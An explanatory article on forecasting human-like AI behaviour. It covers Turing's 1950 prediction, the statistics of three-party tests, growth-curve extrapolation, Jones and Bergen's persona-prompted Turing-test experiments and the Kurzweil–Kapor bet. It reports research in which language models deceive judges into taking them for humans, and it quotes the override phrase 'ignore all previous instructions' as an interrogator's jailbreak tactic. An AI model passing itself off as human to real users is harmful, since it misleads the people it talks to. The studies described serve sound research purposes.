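# Forecasting When Robots and AI Systems Could Match Human Behaviour

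## What is being forecast, and by what methods

Forecasts of human-like machine behaviour estimate when a machine will do something as a person does it, or at least as well. They go back at least to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing described his imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Later forecasters have put dates on long conversations, synthetic voices and faces, simulated survey answers, running, housework, and robots that pass for people on sight. Some extended trends in past measurements. Others polled specialists, asked the users of a website, or bet their own money. Their dates are hard to compare, partly because the methods differ and the forecasters often had different events in mind.

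### Capability and behavioural realism

Capability is whether a machine can do a task well, in a humanlike way or not. Behavioural realism is how hard it is for observers or a statistical test to tell the machine's behaviour from a person's. A humanoid (a robot with a roughly human body plan) that outruns every living athlete is capable, but its times alone would show that it isn't a person. A chatbot that makes typing errors and pauses before answering may pass for a person but be a worse source of information than one that does neither.

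Greater capability can even make an AI less convincing as a human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges decide which of two partners was a person and which was a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more. Some judges picked the person because that partner didn't know something they expected any AI to know. To convince such judges, a model would have to respond as if it lacked knowledge that it has.

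Realism also depends on variety, which a single conversation can't show. In *The Human-or-Machine Issue*, Harel and Marron (2024) list variety among the differences between humans and machines that ordinary people might notice: several people doing the same task differ more from one another than several machines of the same model do, and one person repeating a task is less consistent than one machine. A thousand machine-written answers could therefore each look human but be too similar to look human as a group.

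Developers do not always want realism. Harel and Marron raise the possibility that imitating humans will not matter, because people will prefer to openly use what machines do better. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) reports experiments in which listeners compared synthetic voices with those of actors, and judged separately which voice was more human-like and which they preferred for the conversation.

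A machine may also be able to do something before people put it to use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under human direction, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when ordinary products use it, and when it measurably affects society. Its historical example is electricity in American manufacturing, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted. A computer scientist who forecasts 2030 and an economist who forecasts 2045 may both be right, because they are dating different events. Similarly, a robot may fold a shirt once in a laboratory well before a household can buy one to do its laundry.

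### The terms of an indistinguishability test

A claim that people cannot tell a machine from a person has a definite meaning only once someone specifies who the judges are, how long they have, what they can see and hear, whether they are trying to identify the machine, and what score counts as a pass.

Jones and Bergen used two groups of judges, psychology undergraduates at one university and paid workers recruited through the website Prolific, so that they could see whether a result was peculiar to one group. Each conversation lasted at most five minutes and typically had eight messages. That is enough for small talk and a question or two, but it gives a judge little time to notice a partner contradicting itself or forgetting what it said earlier, which an hour of conversation might reveal.

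Each channel exposes different behaviour, so success in one is not evidence of success in a richer one. Text hides the voice, the face and the body. Speech adds intonation and the timing of replies, so *Human or Machine?* (2026) introduces a separate test for speech-to-speech systems, which take in speech and answer in speech. It defines 18 dimensions of human-likeness for rating the dialogues. Video adds facial movement. Physical presence adds gait, skin and touch, which decide whether an android, a robot built to look and move like a person, can pass as human.

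The judge's purpose may matter as much as the channel. In Turing's game, the interrogator's only task is to identify the machine, and the interrogator can ask about anything. Harel and Marron contrast this with everyday contact, where the conversation must stay on its subject. A customer asking about a late parcel has no reason to ask for a poem, and may never wonder who is answering. A machine could go unnoticed in thousands of such exchanges and still fail under deliberate questioning.

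The list should also include the machine's instructions. Jones and Bergen tested the same models with a minimal prompt to convince the judge that they were human, and with a persona prompt to play a young introvert who used slang and knew internet culture. The result of such a test applies to the model together with its prompt, and may not hold for the model in ordinary use.

### Chance and the passing score

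In a three-party Turing test, a judge talks with a person and a machine at the same time and says which is the person. The win rate is the share of these tests in which the judge picks the machine. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether the machine sits in seat A or seat B, and that a judge with no clue picks a seat by a second toss. Four combinations are equally likely:

- machine in A, judge picks A: the machine wins
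- machine in A, judge picks B: the person wins
- machine in B, judge picks A: the person wins
- machine in B, judge picks B: the machine wins

The machine wins in two of the four cases, so the chance level is 50%. A judge who always picks seat A produces the same figure, because the machine sits there half the time.

Real judges usually fall between full knowledge and pure guessing. If they recognise the machine in 20 of 100 tests and guess in the other 80, they guess wrong about 40 times, so the machine's win rate is about 40%. This can look like a clear failure even though the judges recognised the machine in only one test out of five.

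A machine with a win rate well above 50% is very convincing, but a statistical test could still tell its behaviour from a person's. If judges pick the machine as the human in 80 of 100 tests, they are responding to some real difference and misreading it. An analyst who reversed every verdict would identify the machine correctly 80 times.

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, meaning not so low that guessing would rarely produce it. This criterion is easier to meet in a small study. With ten tests, pure guessing gives the machine two wins or fewer 5.5% of the time, just above the customary 5% threshold, so a machine with a 20% win rate would pass. With 1,000 tests, guessing gives 450 wins or fewer less than 0.1% of the time, so even a 45% win rate would fail.

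Inattentive judges would also produce a pass of this kind, because it requires only that judges fail to tell the model from the person. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If the judges had been unable to pick out the person even against ELIZA, their verdicts on newer models would have been worthless. Jones and Bergen also applied a stricter test, which required a win rate significantly above 50%.

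In a two-party test, the judge meets one candidate and says whether it is human. The machine's score should be compared with the score real people get, not with 50%, because a judge who calls everybody human gives the machine 100%. If judges call real people human 70% of the time and the machine 50% of the time, the machine falls 20 points short. The three-party test largely avoids this problem because the judge knows that exactly one of the two candidates is a machine and can compare them directly.

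Tests of capability need a threshold, such as a record time over a set distance or a person's success rate at a chore. They don't need a chance level of this sort.

### Growth curves

A forecaster who extends a trend has to assume a shape for it. In the formulas below, y is the measured quantity, y₀ is its starting value, and t is the number of steps (months or years) since the start. Every example starts at 10 and runs for three steps.

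Linear growth adds the same amount at each step:

y(t) = y₀ + ct

With c = 5 the values are 10, 15, 20 and 25.

Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor at each step. If D is the doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles, then

y(t) = y₀ · 2^(t/D)

A quantity that starts at 10 and doubles every step takes the values 10, 20, 40 and 80. Many authors write the same curve as y₀ · e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting value and k is about 0.69 divided by the doubling time, D.

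Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first and flattens towards a ceiling, L:

y(t) = L / (1 + (L/y₀ − 1) · e^(−kt))

With a ceiling of L = 100 and a growth rate of k = 0.69, which would double the quantity at every step if there were no ceiling, a quantity that starts at 10 rises to 18.2, 30.8 and 47.1. It grows fastest at half the ceiling and then slows, reaching 64.0, 78.0 and 87.7 in the next three steps.

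In faster-than-exponential growth the percentage gain itself keeps rising. The hyperbola is the usual example:

y(t) = C / (T − t)

With C = 40 and T = 4, the values are 10, 13.3, 20 and 40. At step 4 the formula would divide by zero, so the curve rises without limit as it approaches that step. Over the first three steps it lies below the exponential example, so the name of a curve is a poor guide to its height in the near term.

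In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of what might happen if AI systems sped up AI research, Ord (2026) describes several of these shapes with the equation dy/dt = k · y^r, where dy/dt is the rate of change. Growth is linear when r is 0 and exponential when r is 1. Any r above 1 gives a hyperbolic kind of growth, in which the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord takes this as a sign that the equation will stop matching reality before that date. He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, successive gains of 10%, 20% and 30% take a quantity from 10 to 11, 13.2 and 17.2, and the percentages could keep rising in this way with the quantity still finite at every date.

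The hardest shapes to tell apart in practice are the exponential and the early logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, start from the equation behind the logistic curve:

dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L)

When y is 1% of the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.99, so the equation is nearly dy/dt = ky, the equation of exponential growth. When y is half the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.5, and growth runs at half the exponential rate. The table shows three curves that start at 1 with the same initial growth rate.

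| Step | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32.0 | 31.0 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.2 | 39.3 |
| 7 | 128.0 | 113.6 | 56.4 |
| 8 | 256.0 | 204.0 | 72.1 |

Through step 3, measurement errors of 10% would hide every difference between the columns. By step 8, the exponential is more than three times the lower logistic. Early data therefore tell us much about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the turning point. Sandberg and colleagues construct a worse case, a family of S-shaped curves that stay exactly exponential up to half their ceiling, so that even perfect measurements below that level could not reveal the ceiling. The same problem arises with AI data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*,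 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to data that others had read as exponential, and conceded that the data alone could not rule out either curve.

The shape of a progress curve depends partly on the measure used. A success rate cannot pass 100%, so its curve must eventually flatten however fast the machines improve. The evaluation organisation METR avoids this ceiling by measuring an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length has no fixed maximum, so the time horizon can in principle keep doubling.

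### Forecasting methods

Extending a measured trend means fitting one of these curves to past scores and finding the date when it crosses a threshold. The method uses observable data, but it assumes the trend will continue, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Surveys ask experts for a date, or for the probability that something will happen by a given date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) justifies asking experts on the grounds that some aspects of progress are hard to quantify. But the answers change with the wording of the question, and Sarma and colleagues point out that no expert has a track record on an event that has never happened.

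Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine many users' forecasts into a community prediction, while prediction markets let people trade on the outcome. Both need resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether the event has happened. Sarma and colleagues suspect that these criteria lead to earlier forecast dates because they describe something narrower and easier than the broad idea behind the question. In a public bet, two named people stake money or reputation on opposite answers. They have to agree on terms in advance, but the bet records only their two views and gives no probability unless they also agree on odds. In a task-by-task assessment, someone breaks a job or a human ability into parts and judges what machines can do now and what is still missing for each part. This can identify the bottleneck, but a machine that can do every part separately may still fail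 when it has to do them in sequence.

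## Turing's forecast of 1950 and the five-minute text test

### The forecast and its arithmetic

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the imitation game. He expected it to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also believed that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object.

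Turing defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in, which is the number of bits it can hold. His 10⁹ bits come to 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer on which he ran programs held about 165,000 bits, so he expected a store roughly 6,000 times larger.

Turing based this figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He leaned towards the low end, and supposed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of the total, while most of it held visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if playing the game well took more than 10⁹ bits, at least against a blind opponent. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits. He thought a store of 10⁷ bits was already practicable in 1950. He saw little need for faster machines, since some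 of their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than the nerve cells they corresponded to.

The remaining problem was to write the program. Turing produced about 1,000 digits of program a day. Sixty people working at his pace every day for fifty years would produce:

1,000 × 60 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

Sixty programmers working for fifty years would fill the store, if they threw nothing away. But the calculation doesn't explain the date, because Turing assumed the fifty years. The same calculation gives five years with 600 programmers and five hundred years with six. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

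Turing was more accurate about the main obstacle than about the date. He thought the main problem was programming, and he wanted a faster method than having sixty people write instructions. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Developers of language models took a broadly similar route. Instead of writing rules for the replies, they train models to learn statistical patterns from text and then train them further with rewards.

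### Why the forecast asked for only 30%

Under Turing's forecast, the interrogator is right at most 70% of the time, so the machine needs to win only 30% of games, well below the 50% that a modern three-party test requires. The forecast could come true even if interrogators recognised the machine in 40 games out of 100 and guessed in the other 60, since they would get half of those guesses wrong.

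Turing didn't say that a machine with this score would have passed. When he introduced the game, he proposed a different comparison. A man and a woman play first, and the man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's paper, interprets the threshold as the success rate of men who impersonate women by typed message. Turing gave no figure for that rate. In a radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), he changed the rules again. A jury would judge many times and would sometimes question a real man instead of a machine, which is closer to a two-party test.

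The organisers of a 2014 event at the Royal Society in London used 30% as a pass mark. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced ten of thirty judges in five-minute typed conversations. The University of Reading announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a program had passed the test for the first time. Critics rejected the claim, partly because they thought the character of a young foreigner masked odd answers, as Physics Today reported in *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014). The pass mark was also doubtful because, according to an article in The Conversation, Turing's original version required the machine to mislead the interrogator as often as a human player did.

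With only thirty judges, luck could also have decided the outcome. According to the organisers' blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, the program had convinced 25% of judges that it was human in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012. A program that fools a quarter of judges on average will fool ten or more out of thirty about one time in five.

### The experiments of Jones and Bergen

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a two-party test that anyone could join online. With its best prompt, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 22% for ELIZA, 20% for the older GPT-3.5 and 66% for real people.

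A three-party test is usually harder for the machine to pass. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) cites two earlier three-party experiments in which judges detected older language models more than 90% of the time. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. Jones and Bergen preregistered their experiments, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses in advance.

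For the five-minute tests, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 Prolific workers. The undergraduates averaged about 21 years old and the Prolific workers 39. After exclusions, they had 1,023 games to analyse.

Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw the two conversations on a split screen and sent the first message in each. The players then took turns, with at most 300 characters per message. When the five minutes ran out, or earlier if they had made up their minds, interrogators said which witness they thought was human, how confident they were, and why. They didn't learn whether they were right. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that they wouldn't arrive implausibly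 fast.

Over their four rounds as interrogator, participants met GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B with the same prompt, one of those two models without the persona, and a control, which was either ELIZA or GPT-4o without a persona. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona, a young introvert who used slang, after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. The prompt for models without a persona still included the instructions given to human players, a description of the interface, news from after the end of their training, and local knowledge, such as the pay on Prolific or the psychology courses then on offer.

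The table gives the win rates.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, both models passed in both groups because their win rates were not significantly below 50%. GPT-4.5's win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, and LLaMA's was among the Prolific workers only. Without the persona, both models clearly failed among the undergraduates. They technically passed among the Prolific workers, but each played only 70 to 76 games there, so only a win rate below about 40% would have counted as a failure. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's overall win rate, and without it GPT-4.5 did not do significantly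 better than ELIZA in either group.

The gap between GPT-4o at 21% and GPT-4.5 at 73% is a poor measure of progress from one model to the next, because GPT-4o was tested without a persona. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) found that GPT-4o's results depended heavily on its prompt. They had 50 people read transcripts of earlier two-party tests and say whether each witness was human. When the prompt only told GPT-4o to persuade the interrogator that it was human, readers took it for a person 30% of the time. A sarcastic, moody character raised the figure to 64%, and an informal one that made spelling and grammar mistakes raised it to 84%. Readers recognised the real people as human only 73% of the time.

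### What the judges went by

Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, an addition and a chess move. His imaginary witness declines to write the sonnet, takes about thirty seconds over the addition, and gives a total that is 100 too low, the kind of mistake a person makes. Jones and Bergen found that judges in real tests seldom asked such questions. The judges made small talk in 61% of games and probed opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

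Interrogators were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences, perhaps because training text is full of descriptions of what it is like to fall in love or feel the wind. They were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model drop its role, but few did either. Jones and Bergen couldn't tell whether these tactics improved accuracy or whether better interrogators happened to use them.

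When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%), such as a typing error, followed by the flow of the exchange (23%). Many had only a gut feeling. Verdicts tended to be most accurate when they were based on how directly a witness handled questions or on what the witness didn't know. ELIZA was sometimes judged human partly because of what interrogators expected from modern AI. One interrogator who picked it as the person wrote that an AI wouldn't be so rude.

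Undergraduates identified the person more often than Prolific workers did. The students asked more logic and mathematics questions, but they were also more accurate with all but one of the other strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest that shared surroundings helped, since one student can ask another about lunch on campus or the latest slang. The students still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in more than two-thirds of games.

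### Why 73% does not mean "more human than humans"

The university announced the result as *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. A win rate so far above 50% shows that GPT-4.5 behaved differently from the human witnesses, and that judges mistook those differences for signs of a human.

Jones and Bergen explain that an interrogator compares each witness with their own ideas of how people write and how AI writes. A witness does well by seeming more like a person and less like an AI. Someone who writes carefully and knows a lot may seem more like an AI than a model that writes in lower case and claims not to know things. These ideas change as people get used to chatbots, so the same transcripts could produce a different score in a few years.

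Jones and Bergen argue that a 73% win rate doesn't necessarily mean a model has failed a test of indistinguishability, because people also differ in how human they seem to strangers. If two people competed as witnesses, judges might pick one of them most of the time, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't a person. They add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, a role the experimenters had selected for its success.

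The reply works for a single conversation. But GPT-4.5 played the same character 254 times across the experiment, against a varied set of people. A judge who read many conversations in a row might notice the repetition.

Jones and Bergen also argue that superficial tricks can't explain the success, because a machine that reaches 50% has to seem more human than half the real people it meets. This is too strong, because if judges decide by spelling and slang, a machine that imitates those can beat a person who writes in full sentences. Style was the reason judges gave most often.

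### Short conversations, ordinary judges and written roles

The five-minute limit comes from Turing, but the five-minute games suggested that judges may benefit from more time, since interrogators did better against LLaMA the longer they talked. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third experiment with 205 Prolific workers and 396 games, each lasting 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona.

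GPT-5 had a win rate of 59%, LLaMA 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed again, though GPT-5's margin above 50% was only marginally significant after Jones and Bergen corrected for the number of comparisons. The number of messages had no effect on accuracy. LLaMA scored nine points lower than it had with Prolific workers in the five-minute games, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. GPT-5, although newer, scored well below GPT-4.5's result with Prolific workers. The cause is unclear because both the model and the duration had changed.

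Judges still could not identify the machines when the test was extended from five minutes to 15, but 15 minutes is still short. Jones and Bergen say that tests of an hour or more might be harder to pass. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor's bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 calls for two-hour interviews.

The judges had no special training. In the 2024 study, people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at detecting the models. In the three-party experiments, however, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy. Rathi and colleagues' readers judged 50 transcripts each without improving, but nobody told them when they were wrong. Jones and Bergen accept that experts, judges with money at stake, or judges who practise with feedback might do better, and they didn't test any of these groups. This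 limits what one can conclude about how detectable the models are, but it doesn't count against Turing's forecast, which was about an average interrogator.

The models' dependence on a persona is harder to assess. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs some instructions, including ELIZA, and that a language model without any would fail by admitting what it is. Developers could also train the same manner into a model so that it needed no prompt. These are good reasons to count the pass. But Jones and Bergen concede that the models could not easily work out for themselves what would look human, even when the prompt told them that they were in a Turing test. In the UC San Diego announcement, Bergen distinguishes the ability to appear humanlike from the ability to figure out how to do so. The experiments demonstrate the first ability, but they relied on a person to figure out what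 would appear humanlike.

GPT-4.5's results are much stronger evidence than Eugene Goostman's. GPT-4.5 played 254 games to Goostman's 30, won most of them, and didn't have the excuse of writing in a foreign language. Judges also rejected ELIZA in the same experiments. However, GPT-4.5's persona, a casual, introverted teenager, may have excused short or vague answers, and critics had also complained about Goostman's persona.

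Jones and Bergen worked on all of these language-model experiments. Their results hold across two groups of participants and two time limits, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent laboratories. The two earlier three-party tests they cite had detection rates above 90%, but used older models, so they don't directly contradict the later results. The difference shows how much the outcome can vary with the model and the set-up.

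### How late was Turing?

The scores do not follow a growth curve that a forecaster could have extended. In the 2024 study, a program from the 1960s did about as well as GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as either. This apparent half-century plateau and jump may partly reflect the prompts used. Changing the prompt alone moved GPT-4o from 30% to 84%, so differences between prompts could be larger than differences between models. A straight line through Eugene Goostman's three scores would have reached 50% in about 2026 or 2027, very near the true date, but only by coincidence, because a different technology produced the pass.

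In 1950, Turing predicted what machines would do in about fifty years, or around 2000. How much later than that his forecast came true depends on the threshold and on which experiment one accepts. The table lists the date each result first became public.

| Reading of the threshold | Win rate needed | First result that meets it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast, accepting the 2014 event | 30% | Eugene Goostman, 2014 | 14 years |
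| The forecast, in a controlled three-party test | 30% | GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1-405B with personas, 2025 | 25 years |
| Judges do no better than chance | 50% | The same two models, 2025 | 25 years |
| As many errors as in the man–woman game | Unknown | Cannot be scored without a human baseline | Unknown |

The 2014 result is too weak to support the first row, because of its small sample and for the reasons its critics gave. A delay of 25 years is the best-supported answer, since Turing expected success to take fifty years and it took at most about seventy-five. The delay may be a little shorter for the 30% threshold. GPT-4 passed as human in about half of its two-party games in the 2024 study, and a slightly earlier model with a good persona might have reached 30% in a three-party test if someone had run one.

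The 30% threshold is very low. GPT-4.5 and LLaMA passed it overall even without a persona, although neither did so among the undergraduates. ELIZA won 31 of 133 five-minute games, a sample small enough that its long-run rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 31%. A simple program from 1966 may therefore have come close to Turing's figure, at least with judges in the 2020s, some of whom took it for the human because it was unlike the AI they knew. Judges in 1966 or 2000 would have had different expectations, and no experiment today can show how they would have voted.

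Turing's storage estimate is also hard to score. LLaMA-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, some 6,500 times the 10⁹ bits Turing allowed. But Jones and Bergen were not looking for the smallest model that could pass, so Turing's estimate may have been closer than this comparison suggests.

Turing's forecast about language has not clearly come true, since someone who says in 2026 that machines think should still expect to be contradicted. Jones and Bergen treat the intelligence of language models as still under debate. They offer one interpretation in which the Turing test measures humanlikeness and gives only indirect evidence of intelligence.

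## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet and the long conversation test

GPT-4.5 achieved its 73% win rate in five-minute conversations with ordinary judges. A much longer test will decide a bet made in 2002. Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. Wired reported in May 2002 that theirs was the first wager on Long Bets, a project that Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly set up to bring money and accountability to public predictions. Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002) gives the stake as $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

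### The rules

Kurzweil drew up the rules in consultation with Kapor and published them in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. The committee picks three judges and three human foils, the people who compete with the computer. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.

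Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a trial. A session has at least three trials, or 72 hours. The judges can ask about anything. The foils and the computer may all invent life stories, although a person can also simply tell the truth. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges call it human.
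- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils. A computer with ranks of 2, 3 and 4 has a median of 3.

Even a perfect imitator could easily fail. Suppose the judges cannot tell the candidates apart, so they rank them at random, and each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine. The computer then fools at least two judges 84% of the time but meets the ranking condition only 56% of the time. Its median rank is 3 or 4 in half of all trials, which is always enough, and a median of 2 is enough in another 6%. Any computer that meets the ranking condition here has also fooled at least two judges, so its chance of passing a trial is 56%, the same as a real person would have in its place.

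### Kurzweil's route to 2029

Kurzweil treated hardware and software as separate problems. He estimated the brain's processing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per connection per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

He expected conventional silicon chips to reach this figure before 2020. He thought Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, would end within about fifteen years, but that computing power would keep growing through a series of S-curves, with a new technology taking over as the old one flattens. Chips were the fifth in the series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He also believed that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially.

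Kurzweil considered the software harder than the hardware. He proposed copying the brain's methods. Scientists had already modelled about two dozen of its several hundred regions, and he expected that within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells would map its connections from inside the capillaries. Engineers would then build a machine on the same principles and educate it, partly by having it read all human literature and millions of websites.

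The hardware forecast was sound, since the fastest supercomputers passed 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second well before 2020. The software forecast was mostly wrong about the method. Kurzweil planned for a map of the brain to come first and reading on an enormous scale to come last, but developers of language models made reading the main stage without waiting for the map. His date has held up better than his reasons for it, because he could extrapolate from hardware roughly when enough computing power would be available, but not what kind of program would use it.

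Kurzweil also claimed that no collection of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed Turing test without fully human intelligence. The five-minute results are some evidence against this claim, because a persona with slang and a casual manner doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. He could reply that five minutes with untrained judges is not a properly designed test. He had already rejected the claims made for Eugene Goostman and expected a long period of dubious announcements, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google* reported in May 2026 that he still forecast 2029 and thought the date might be conservative.

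### Kapor's argument from the body

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that people learn mainly from experience and that book learning builds on that experience. Much of what they know about their bodies, senses and feelings is tacit. They can't fully put it into words, so a computer could not learn it by reading. Kapor concluded that a computer would fail against "a smart judge bent on exposing it" with questions about human experience. He also pointed to the field's history of over-optimism, such as the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that were supposed to match human specialists but worked only in narrow domains.

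Kurzweil answered that a machine only has to react convincingly to emotion to pass the test, whether or not it feels any. He agreed that responding well to emotion was the most complex thing people do, but saw it as one more ability of the brain that engineers could copy. He accepted that a body matters but thought a virtual one would be enough, because he expected that by 2029 people would spend much of their time in virtual reality that engaged all the senses. In 2026 that forecast looks very unlikely to come true, but language models have passed text tests without a real or virtual body.

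Kapor predicted that a machine built by scanning a library would be easy to recognise. Language models are close to such a machine, yet most judges have not recognised them in short conversations. He seems to have underestimated how much people write about experience. A model trained on many descriptions of fear can give the kind of answer a frightened person would type, even if it has never been afraid.

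In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested this in longer games in Finland. They expected the machine to fail because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from, and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the formal language. In earlier imitation games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority.

Thirty-six volunteers each played judge and human witness at the same time, in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The judge sent each question to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2 and compared the two answers. Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the same description of the experiment as the participants and had it write its own role prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the person's answer. Having the model write its own prompt weakens the objection that models pass only when a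 person works out how they can seem human.

Seventeen of the 36 final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The model passed by the researchers' criterion that judges do no better than chance. But the sample was small, and judges who were right 60% of the time would do this badly in about one experiment in five.

The judges' reasons test Kapor's argument more directly. Segersven and Henttonen sorted 178 question-and-answer rounds by what the judge relied on. They scored each group by subtracting the number of wrong verdicts from the number of correct ones and dividing by the total. A score of 1 means every verdict was correct, and 0 is chance level.

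| What the judge relied on | Rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, feelings, tastes and routines | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known or supposed limits of AI | 24 | 0.29 |
| The body, the senses and the physical surroundings | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Questions about the body and the senses did not help the judges identify the machine, although Kapor's argument implies that they should have. Fourteen rounds are too few to settle the matter. Signs of a personal life helped a little, which mildly supports Kapor, but judges who used them, or who looked for signs of a body, were less confident in their final verdicts. Language misled the judges most, because many took colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author and the model could produce it too.

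Kapor's argument is stronger when the judges are specialists. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers can judge such answers from their own experience. This supports a narrower claim than Kapor's, that a machine without a body will have trouble convincing judges who share some demanding physical experience and ask about it.

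### Whether more time helps the judge

The Finnish games were all shorter than the bet's two-hour interviews, and the shortest lasted a quarter as long. Each judge asked only about five questions, partly because they also had to answer someone else's. In two hours of continuous chat, a judge could ask far more questions and return to earlier answers.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that longer conversations give judges more evidence. It cites tests on WhatsApp by Restrepo Echavarría, in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten tests after about seven minutes. Ten tests of an older model are weak evidence about current ones. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found no significant effect of length when people tried to tell real online group discussions from generated ones. At 16 posts their performance was close to chance, perhaps because they lost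 focus. But they could only read the discussions, and extra length may help more when judges can ask questions. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, however, judges could ask whatever they liked, and the number of messages still made no difference to accuracy.

Models have now passed tests of five minutes, 15 minutes and up to 100 minutes. These durations can't be used to plot a growth curve, because the experimenters chose them and the models passed at each one. To measure progress, researchers would have to find the length at which judges start to win, then repeat the measurement with newer models. Without those measurements, forecasts of the long test depend on judgement.

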